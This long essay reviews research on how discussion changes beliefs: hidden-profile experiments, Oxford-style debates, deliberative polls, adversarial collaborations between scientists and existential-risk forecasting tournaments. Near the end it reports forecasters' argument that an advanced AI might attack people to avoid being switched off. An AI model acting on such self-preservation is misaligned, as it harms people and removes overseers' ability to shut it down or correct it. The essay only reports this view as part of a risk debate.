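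Groups search harder for an answer if they believe they can find it. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992) describes an experiment with a murder mystery in which the critical clues were divided among each group's members. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to identify the murderer, 67 percent did so, compared with 35 percent of the groups that believed the evidence was insufficient and that they had to make a judgement. The groups that expected a solution also talked more about the critical clues. People who assume that a question is a matter of opinion may therefore miss evidence that would answer it.

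### Many small discussions

Discussion can also improve numerical estimates, which are harder to prove than the answer to a logic puzzle. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People first answered alone, then formed groups of five to discuss four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

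The researchers had complete answers from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49.2 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. Thinking again did not explain the improvement, because averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3 percent on questions they had not discussed.

A single group's answer was no better than the average of five people's first answers, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Discussion made answers within a group more alike but moved different groups' answers further apart, so the groups' errors partly cancelled out when the researchers averaged them. Someone watching one group converge could not have told whether its answer was a good one. Averaging the verdicts of several judges of the same AI debate could help in a similar way only if the judges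 make different errors.

In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in online chatrooms and examined what people wrote. Some groups pooled their guesses, while others broke the question into parts. For instance, they reasoned that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building with 3.5-metre storeys, which gives 350 metres, 26 metres too high. Groups that broke the question down made smaller errors, although the correlation was only about 0.2. In a further experiment, the researchers told some groups to break the problem down and others to combine their initial estimates, and found that breaking it down caused the improvement.

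### Real and assigned opponents

If group members keep facts to themselves because they agree too soon, disagreement might bring those facts out. Stasser and Titus tested this by splitting their students' initial support between the two weaker candidates, and it did not help. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) ran a larger experiment in which 135 groups of three chose among four job applicants. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best applicant. Groups whose members disagreed found the best applicant significantly more often, even when all of them were wrong at the start, and more often still when one member was right, mainly because they discussed the applicants more intensively.

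These people sincerely disagreed because they had read different facts. In an AI debate with assigned answers, a model may have to argue for an answer it would not have chosen. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested something similar by telling each group member to argue for one candidate and against the other two. The advocates brought up more facts than groups in free discussion did, including facts that only one member had known. However, according to Nicholson and colleagues, they did not make better decisions. The people who had just argued for a candidate also had to choose the winner, whereas an AI debate has a separate judge.

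Assigning a devil's advocate to attack whatever the group favours has had more success. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict. The researchers warn that the benefit may shrink when the facts are harder to piece together. None of these experiments compared a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter, so they don't show which works better. A sincere dissenter in a hidden profile has the clear advantage of knowing facts that the others lack, whereas someone who is only playing the part may have nothing new to add.

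Groups can also look for objections without an opponent. Nicholson and colleagues asked groups choosing a job candidate to imagine that their choice had turned out badly and to explain why. These groups exchanged more information and made better choices.

### Opponents in court

British and American courts use an adversarial procedure, in which each side presents its own case, while the inquisitorial procedure common in continental Europe has the judge lead the investigation. The economist Hyun Song Shin compared the two in a mathematical model in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*. He found that an arbitrator does better by hearing two self-interested parties than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator's own investigation would on average be as informative as what the two parties know.

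The procedures may also differ when the decisive fact never comes out. Block and Parker (2000) examined this situation with experimental data in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*. A judge in an adversarial procedure can sometimes draw a conclusion from a party's silence. Suppose a builder says a client never paid, the client says she did, and the judge thinks each is equally likely to be right. The builder's lawyer points out that the client has no receipt. If 80 percent of clients who pay keep a receipt, the lack of one should lower the judge's probability that she paid from 50 to about 17 percent.

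The lawyer has pointed to a document that ought to exist but has added no new one. How much this helps the judge depends on how often such documents exist, which the judge has to learn from another source. If only 10 percent of paying clients keep receipts, the probability that the client paid falls only to about 47 percent, and the judge still has almost no evidence either way.

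## What do public debates and deliberative polls change?

The card puzzles have known correct answers, but few motions in public debates do, so the people who run debates and deliberative polls measure changes of opinion instead. They have learned a good deal about what changes people's minds, but much less about whether the new opinions are closer to the truth.

### What wins an Oxford-style debate

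Intelligence Squared, an American series of Oxford-style debates, publishes its transcripts and audience votes. In 30 percent of the 108 debates studied in *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates*, the result was close, with the two sides' gains in vote share differing by less than 10 points.

Debaters on both sides spent more of the discussion on their own opening points than on their opponents'. But winners were more likely than losers to take up new points that the other side raised during the discussion, usually to attack them. In the debate about millennials, one side said that the young had an advantage as "digital natives". The other side, which won, replied that people from the previous generation had founded the companies that made them digital natives. A program using patterns like these could pick the winner up to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

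In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tested whether content as well as style affects who wins a debate. They assumed that some topics help one side however its speakers present them. In a debate about the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people helps the side that wants abolition. Across 118 debates, their model correctly predicted 74 percent of winners when it estimated the strength of each topic, and 66 percent when it used only features of the language. It classed 59.5 percent of the winners' arguments as strong, compared with 54.5 percent of the losers'. People who rated the topics without knowing the results found a larger difference in the same direction.

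However, "strong" here means persuasive. The model learned which topics were strong from which side won each debate, so it would also class a false but frightening claim as strong if such claims tended to win votes.

The side that gains more points wins, so the scoring can even favour the wrong side. It is harder for the correct side to win when more listeners already agree with it. If 80 percent of the audience accept a true motion beforehand, its supporters can gain at most 20 points, while its opponents can gain as many as 80.

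### Newcomers and experts at a talk on AI risk

Listeners may also change their minds because they are hearing one side's case for the first time. A public event at Harvard in March 2026 gives some evidence of this. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent 13 minutes arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values relatively well because they learn from human writing.

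In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and 89 answered both before and after the event. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The median makes the change look larger than it was, because 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times and the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

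| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people's estimates did not differ significantly with their familiarity with the subject, but afterwards those less familiar with it gave higher estimates. One possible explanation is that newcomers learned good arguments that the experts had already taken into account. Another is that newcomers were easier to persuade because they didn't know the objections. The correct answer isn't known, so we can't tell which group ended up closer to it.

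The audience also became more confident, and newcomers' confidence rose the most. Kestin and Soares took this as a sign that people had revised their beliefs instead of becoming more uncertain. But a persuasive talk can make people more confident whether it is right or wrong. The study also had no control group, its audience had chosen to attend, and its two authors were the speaker and the moderator. The result for experts depends on just two people who lowered their estimates.

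### A weekend in Dallas

Deliberative polls avoid some of these problems by using random samples, balanced materials and, where possible, a control group. In September 2019, the organisers of one such poll, America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions without a briefing or discussions.

At the event described in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021), participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The proposals covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants discussed them in groups of about 13, without voting or trying to reach a consensus, and gave their final ratings in a confidential questionnaire.

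The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15 percent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans the other. Most members of each party who took a position were also on the same side of the scale as their party's extreme.

After the weekend, the two parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 19, the parties had moved significantly closer or ended up on the same side. That count was 20 when the researchers compared the changes with those in the control group.

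On each of the proposals below, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap between them narrowed because one moved further.

| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |

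People who started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opposites on all 26 proposals. Some of this was bound to happen, because people at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inwards, but the change was still significant compared with the control group. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. On a 100-point scale, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed.

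A later event in Philadelphia in 2025 had 175 participants. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, support for giving Taiwan military help if China invaded rose from 35 to 69 percent. It rose 40 points among Democrats and 30 among Republicans.

The Dallas survey did include seven factual questions, which could be marked right or wrong. The organisers' executive summary, *America in One Room*, reports that participants' average score on them rose from 46 to 60 percent, while the control group's rose by one point. About half of the participants' gain came from one question, according to Rosenberg (2019), in *Civil discourse over "civil war"*. The share who knew that about 10 million undocumented immigrants lived in the United States rose from 20.5 to 74 percent. The average gain on the other six questions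 was therefore only about 7 points.

Participants learned some facts, but this does not explain their new opinions. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. That question is partly about values, so the number of immigrants doesn't decide it alone. James Fishkin told Rosenberg that opinions changed mainly because people had listened to the other side and thought about the consequences. Fishkin and colleagues also point to earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

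### Ten months later

The researchers asked about the 26 polarised proposals again in July 2020. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The average score on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose to 4.01 by July. Across all five areas, the average fell from 4.14 to 3.87, then rose to 4.05. Compared with the control group, there seemed to be no lasting effect on participants' policy views. Their warmer feelings towards the other party had faded too.

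Other differences lasted longer. Participants followed the 2020 election campaign more closely than the control group, and more of them learned which party controlled each house of Congress. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 percentage points among participants and 4 in the control group.

Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which people became more engaged in politics and voted more in line with their policy views. Participants started about a third of a point more liberal than the control group on the 10-point scale. After adjusting for this and for differences such as education, the researchers still found more support for Biden than they expected, mainly among people with moderate views. But they estimated that the shift in policy views over the weekend raised the chance of voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points, which leaves most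 of the difference unexplained.

They also argue that a deliberative poll can succeed as a consultation even if participants later return to their old views, because its purpose is to record what participants think while the arguments are fresh. This is reasonable if people judge better after a balanced discussion than during an election campaign, when they are back among their usual friends and news sources.

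### Why some groups become more extreme

Discussion can also push people further in the direction they already lean. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the "law of group polarization" and gives two reasons for it. The first is that people in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for their own side. Suppose five neighbours mildly favour a new cycle lane, each for a different reason, and none of them knows a good argument against it. After talking, each knows five reasons in favour and may support the lane strongly. The second is social comparison: people adjust their views to match those of the people around them, or go a little further.

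A deliberative poll uses briefing materials and moderators to supply arguments that a group might not think of, and confidential questionnaires to reduce the pressure to conform.

*Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 studies of group discussion, from classroom exercises lasting under an hour to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends. Discussion was found to increase polarisation in 29 studies and to reduce it in 31. The other 20 found no effect or had mixed results.

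The format of the discussion may explain part of the split. Among studies of groups with mixed membership, 55 percent found less polarisation and 26 percent found more. Among the 11 studies of like-minded groups, 27 percent found less and 64 percent found more. Studies with a facilitator also found reductions more often than studies without one. A good facilitator may make sure people hear both sides, but Caluwaerts and colleagues note that facilitators might also reveal what result the researchers hope for.

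Another difficulty is that researchers use "polarisation" in two ways. Some mean that a group moves together towards one extreme, and others mean that its members move towards opposite extremes. If all five neighbours become strong supporters of the cycle lane, they have polarised in the first sense, but they may agree with each other more than before.

Results also varied by academic field, with most studies in political science journals finding that discussion reduced polarisation and most in social psychology journals finding that it increased polarisation. Political scientists more often study long, moderated discussions, but journals may also be more likely to publish results that fit their field's expectations. Of the 80 studies, 71 measured opinions immediately after the discussion, so few could detect a later reversal like the one after the Dallas weekend.

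### Who agrees with whom

Measures of polarisation can also miss many changes in opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether people changed places relative to each other. Suppose five people rate a proposal from 0 to 10, and discussion has one of two results.

| Person | Before | Everyone moves halfway to 5 | People change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 6 |
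| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cal | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dee | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Eve | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Both results contain the same five ratings, so their average and spread are the same. But in the last column Ana, who was the most opposed, is now more favourable than everyone except Eve.

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures this difference. It is the number of pairs of people who stay in the same order, minus the number who reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five people make ten pairs. If everyone moves halfway to 5, all ten pairs keep their order and τ is 1. In the last column, Ana reverses order with Ben, Cal and Dee, and Cal reverses order with Dee. The other six pairs keep their order, so τ is (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2.

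Goyal and colleagues applied this measure to two online deliberative polls. In the first, held in 2022, 6,342 participants in 32 countries discussed safety in virtual worlds. In the second, held in 2023, 1,529 participants in four countries discussed generative AI. Participants changed places more than the control group did on 97 percent of the questions in the first poll and 93 percent in the second.

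The difference was consistent but small. In the first poll, the median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group, so about 62 and 65 percent of pairs kept their order. Most of the reshuffling therefore happened even without discussion, when people answered the same questions a second time. Goyal and colleagues think the extra reshuffling suggests that participants reconsidered their views. It might also mean that some were confused, since τ falls when people answer at random.

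The spread of opinion among participants widened on 39 percent of the questions in the first poll and 9 percent in the second, and narrowed on the rest. In the control groups, it narrowed on almost every question, typically by 6 or 7 percent. Without these groups, the researchers might have attributed agreement to discussion when it came from answering a survey twice. The Harvard study could not rule out this kind of effect.

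To find out what changes people's opinions, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to classify 6,232 statements from a third event, held at American colleges and universities. Opinions shifted further towards a proposal in groups where more of the statements supported it, even among participants who said nothing on that topic. This link was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, but not when they introduced new ideas. The event had no control group, and people who had already changed their minds may have spoken accordingly, so the discussion may not have caused the shift. The classification also didn't distinguish accurate, typical examples from misleading or unrepresentative ones.

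## What has adversarial collaboration between scientists settled?

Audiences at public debates and deliberative polls can only weigh the evidence that speakers and briefing papers give them. Scientists who disagree can sometimes collect the missing evidence, and in an adversarial collaboration they do this together. The opponents write down what each theory predicts and look for a situation where the predictions differ. An arbiter whom both sides trust helps them design a test and agree which results would count against each theory. Many teams also register the plan publicly, so anyone can see whether they depart from it. The opponents or neutral researchers then run the test, and the joint paper often includes a separate comment from each side.

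### How the method began

In 1988, Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke published what seems to have been the first adversarial collaboration in psychology. Latham had found that letting people help set their own goals made little difference to their performance, while Erez had found that it helped. Locke acted as mediator.

As the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) recounts in *It was science at its best*, Latham and Erez read each other's studies and listed differences that might explain the conflict. Erez had worked in Israel and had people discuss goals in groups of five or six. Latham had worked in the United States and Canada and had each participant discuss the goal with a supervisor or experimenter. They also found differences that their published papers had left out. Latham thanked participants and told them that the goal was difficult but attainable,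 while Erez only gave them a score to reach.

Erez and Latham designed four experiments together and agreed on the main result. People did as well when someone assigned them a goal and encouraged them to accept it as when they helped to set it. Most of the other differences between the two researchers' procedures had little or no effect on performance. Participation may therefore have looked powerful in Erez's studies partly because the comparison group was simply told what goal to meet, without encouragement. The two still disagreed on some points, and each contributor wrote a separate comment at the end of the paper.

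Daniel Kahneman developed a similar method without knowing of this study. In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he described an earlier disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in an effect they were studying. Each designed experiments that the other accepted in advance as a fair test. But whoever got an unwelcome result soon found a reason why it fitted their theory after all, and neither changed their mind.

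Kahneman later tried the method on a dispute with Ralph Hertwig about the conjunction fallacy, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. After reading about a woman who campaigned for women's rights as a student, many people think she is more likely to be "a bank teller and a feminist" than "a bank teller". This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how well the woman fitted a stereotype. According to *Adversarial collaboration dispute protocol*, Hertwig thought they were reading "and" as something closer to "or". In "we invited friends and colleagues", for example, the guests include friends who are not colleagues.

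Kahneman, Hertwig and Mellers published their joint study in 2001. Its results were messy, as they were in all three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations. Each time, both sides made some wrong predictions. The researchers also published rules for future collaborations. Under these rules, opponents should accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose another experiment. Someone who explains away an unwelcome result can therefore turn the explanation into a prediction and test it.

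### Income and happiness

A later dispute, about income and happiness, came closer to a settlement. In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rose with income but levelled off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no levelling off in more than a million real-time reports of people's feelings. Happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling, whether from $50,000 to $100,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000, went with about the same increase in happiness.

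Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed Killingsworth's data, this time looking separately at more and less happy people. They found that happiness did level off, but only among the least happy 20 percent. In that group, happiness rose until an income of about $100,000 and then stopped, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Among people of middling happiness it rose steadily with income, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000.

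An average can hide this pattern. Suppose we compare people who earn $200,000 with people who earn $100,000. In the least happy fifth, the higher earners are no happier. In the middle three-fifths they score one point higher, and in the happiest fifth two points higher. The average difference is one point, so a graph of the averages would not show that income has stopped making a difference to the least happy fifth.

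The 2010 study missed the rest of the pattern because of its questions. People gave yes-or-no answers about their recent feelings, so, as Killingsworth and colleagues explained, a fairly happy person and a very happy one could give the same answers. The questions could still distinguish degrees of unhappiness, and the levelling off occurs among unhappy people. Killingsworth's questions were more sensitive, but his original analysis combined happy and unhappy people. Both studies relied on the wrong assumption that income and happiness are related in the same way for everyone.

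The opponents could agree partly because they already had data both accepted, and because the new analysis explained why each had found what they did. However, Deaton did not take part, and according to the paper, readers should not assume that he endorses its conclusions. The data also show only that income and happiness are correlated, so the collaboration did not settle how much happier a pay rise would make anyone.

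### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in this. Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed integrated information theory, according to which consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole. They expect the network best able to do this to be towards the back of the brain.

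The Cogitate Consortium began planning the test in 2018 and published the results as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of both theories helped choose the predictions and agreed beforehand what would count as a failure. Neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

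The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot two particular pictures, such as a face and an object. When the targets were a face and an object, the letters and shapes were clearly visible but irrelevant to the task, which helped separate the brain activity involved in seeing something from the activity involved in doing the task. The researchers measured the brain's blood flow in 120 people and its magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

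| What the researchers measured | Integrated information theory's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person is seeing | Best at the back, with nothing to gain by adding the front | At the front too | Face or object: both back and front. Which way a face points: clearly at the back, barely or not at all at the front |
| How long the activity lasts | At the back, as long as the picture is visible | At the front, one burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Back: lasting activity in some places. Front: only the first burst |
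| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back with each other, throughout | The back with the front, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory. A second measure found brief links between back and front |

The most serious failure for workspace theory was the missing second burst. In the agreed analysis, none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain recorded both bursts. The researchers doubted that their methods were too weak to detect the pattern, because the same analysis found it at ten electrodes in visual areas.

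The lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain challenged integrated information theory. Information about which way a face was pointing also faded there after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen for longer.

Supporters of integrated information theory replied that the electrodes were in the wrong places to detect the synchronisation. Only 12 were in the early visual areas that mattered for this prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues accepted that this might explain the result, but said their test was the best so far.

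Dehaene (2026) argued in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a lecture at the Collège de France, that the second burst was not a core prediction of workspace theory. He suggested that participants had probably noticed each picture briefly and then thought about something else, so they were not paying attention when it disappeared. This argument had some basis in the plan published in 2023, which Dehaene quoted and which predicts a second burst only if the person consciously notices the disappearance. But the experiment didn't measure whether people noticed, so Dehaene could keep the theory whether or not the burst appeared. Ferrante and colleagues thought that going from a picture to a blank screen was a clear change in experience, and that a workspace ought to register it.

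Dehaene and several colleagues, including Lucia Melloni, one of the consortium's leaders, then ran another experiment, in which participants had to respond to a sound while pictures appeared and disappeared. A picture's appearance slowed their responses considerably, even when the picture was irrelevant, but its disappearance had very little effect. This supports Dehaene's claim that people barely attended to the disappearance. It does not show that they had already stopped seeing the picture, because someone who rejects workspace theory can hold that people still see things they aren't attending to.

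Some of the disagreement was about whether the experiment could test the theories themselves. Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about where and when the brain is active, because the mathematical core of each theory is hard to test directly. They recognised from the start that theorists could revise these claims and keep the core. Dehaene also objected that lasting activity in visual areas is no special success for integrated information theory, since visual neurons respond to pictures even under general anaesthesia.

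The consortium did not name a winner. The New York Times (2025) reported that 124 experts had signed an open letter criticising the project and calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of them, Hakwan Lau, saw no sign that the results had changed either theory. The collaboration established some facts that both theories now have to explain, including the missing second burst. According to Radboud University, the consortium has a second large experiment to analyse. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the theories in monkeys and mice.

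### Language models as assistants

Opponents can spend a long time working out what they disagree about before they design a test. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used large language models for part of this work in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display of many faces. The two opposing groups of researchers disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when the minority in the display is also a minority where they live.

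The models extracted each side's claims from the debate, organised them and suggested experiments. The researchers used this material to identify the central disagreements, then refined the suggested designs into two experiments, which they registered in advance. They varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of participants' communities to separate the effect of the faces from the effect of where people lived.

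People overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the same group was a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two groups of researchers moved closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses. Mellers and colleagues did not compare this project with one that used no AI, so nobody knows whether the models made agreement more likely. Data from human participants decided the dispute. The models helped to organise it but, unlike the models in an AI debate, did not argue for either side.

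### How often opponents change their minds

Most of what researchers know about this comes from a survey by Isch and colleagues. They asked 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their minds. About 34 percent said that someone had, 24 percent said that nobody had, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers, such as that the project had shown when each side's theory applied. Because the question covered both sides, some of the 34 percent may have meant that only their opponent had changed their mind.

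Nobody in the survey said that the results favoured the opponent's theory more than their own, and five people complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. This might be stubbornness, or the results may have been too mixed to justify a complete change of mind. An arbiter of several collaborations told Isch and colleagues that the results usually suggested both sides had been exaggerating. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) complains that the papers are often indecisive and that the opponents agree only that more research is needed. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, because it relied on people's memories and did not measure their beliefs before and after the collaborations.

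Opponents can make some progress by discussion alone. Kahneman spent six or seven years working with Gary Klein, best known for studying how well experts' intuition works. They agreed on three conditions under which people should trust expert intuition, though Klein remained an admirer of it and Kahneman a critic.

A joint experiment produces a result that neither side had before, and other scientists can use it even if the opponents keep their theories. Kahneman pointed to a similar effect in research on behavioural priming, which included a famous finding that people walk more slowly after thinking about old age. When other researchers failed to reproduce such findings, the original researchers did not concede. But Kahneman publicly retracted a chapter he had written about this research, and young scientists learned not to stake their careers on the subject.

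The published collaborations are probably not typical of scientific disputes. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 projects. Everyone who replied had completed a collaboration or nearly done so, although the researchers knew of one team that had given up on a joint paper and published separately. Scientists who suspect that their theory will fail may also refuse to take part. Those who do take part need an opponent they can work with and a disagreement they can test. Forecasters who disagree about the risks of AI have tried a similar collaboration, but they cannot run an experiment to see what will happen decades from now.

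## What happens when people debate questions with little evidence?

No experiment today can show whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100, but people who disagree about it can still debate it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has organised two studies of what happens when they do.

### The persuasion tournament

In the first study, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people estimated the chances of various threats to humanity's survival. Some participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers. Others were superforecasters, generalists whose earlier predictions about events such as foreign elections had been unusually accurate.

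Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made their forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers next merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other, and finally showed each team the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and wrote down their reasons. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the organisers gave the winners cash prizes.

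Rewarding accuracy was harder, because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the people who were right. For questions about the years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the most accurate of these predictions earned the highest scores. This method rewards people for understanding what others think, whether or not those others are right. According to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' views. The two groups predicted the experts' views about equally well.

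The groups disagreed most about AI. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Before discussion | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' estimate as a multiple of superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap halved in percentage points. But both groups had lowered their estimates, so the superforecasters had moved slightly away from the experts, and the experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely. That ratio matters to a government that multiplies the probability of a disaster by its cost, because the experts' estimate makes the result about eight times as large, but a government that only wants to keep the risk below 5 percent can accept either estimate.

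Karger did not put much weight on the narrowing. It was statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, and the forecasters had spent months talking to each other. News about AI safety may also have reassured the experts. Many experts left before the end, which Karger called a big problem for measuring changes of mind. A reader's comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, gives dropout rates of 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters.

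Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and rewards for sharing their best arguments. They thought this would be puzzling if people were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people were looking for support for their existing beliefs and had little fear of being proved wrong.

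Some of the discussions were poor. Karger remembered exchanges in which an expert relied on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinions and not evidence, and the discussion went no further. Discussions went better when one person pointed out a fact that the other had forgotten, and the other agreed and changed a forecast. Similarly, groups in the hidden-profile experiments did better when members mentioned facts that only they knew. On extinction caused by AI, though, participants may have had few such facts to share.

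### Where the two groups agreed

Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability, about 0.004 percent, that asteroids, volcanoes or other natural causes would wipe out humanity by 2100. Scientists can estimate from past events roughly how often some of these dangers occur, such as large asteroids hitting the Earth. The agreement shows that the experts were not more frightened of everything and that the superforecasters did not dismiss every expert estimate.

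The groups were also fairly close on how fast AI would improve. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities. Experts expected one by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. They differed much more about what would follow. Experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2 to 3 percent.

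A survey after the tournament showed that different views about when advanced AI would arrive did not fully explain the disagreement. The organisers asked people to assume that by 2070, AI could cheaply replace human labour or had changed the world to the same extent. Superforecasters who answered this survey raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, while experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, which was still six times as high.

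Participants still disagreed about what such a technology would do and how people would respond. Those who thought the risk was low argued that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill the millions of people who live in remote places. They also expected governments to regulate AI and companies to keep it away from critical systems. Those who thought the risk was high replied that an AI might attack people to avoid being switched off, or use up resources that people need to survive. They expected companies to hand critical systems over to AI because it would run them more efficiently. No AI far more capable than people has existed, so no past case can show which side is right.

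People may also find it hard to express an opinion about such a question as a number. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public how likely extinction from AI was, and their median answer was 2 percent. They then showed the same people a list of unlikely events and their probabilities, such as being killed by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. In a later version without the least likely events, several people chose the lowest number on the list. Karger was unsure whether they had a poor sense of small probabilities or only wanted to say that the risk was tiny. When he gave the interview, the institute had not tried the lists on experts or superforecasters, who may be less easily influenced.

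The two groups agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among ways of reducing these threats, both gave AI the largest share. Someone who puts the probability of a disaster below 1 percent can still think too few people are working to prevent it.

### Eight weeks on one disagreement

Some participants blamed the tournament's format for the lack of agreement. One, commenting on the institute's announcement, wrote that written exchanges were inadequate for such complex subjects. Another often waited more than a week for a reply. The tournament also covered so many topics that participants had little time for any one of them.

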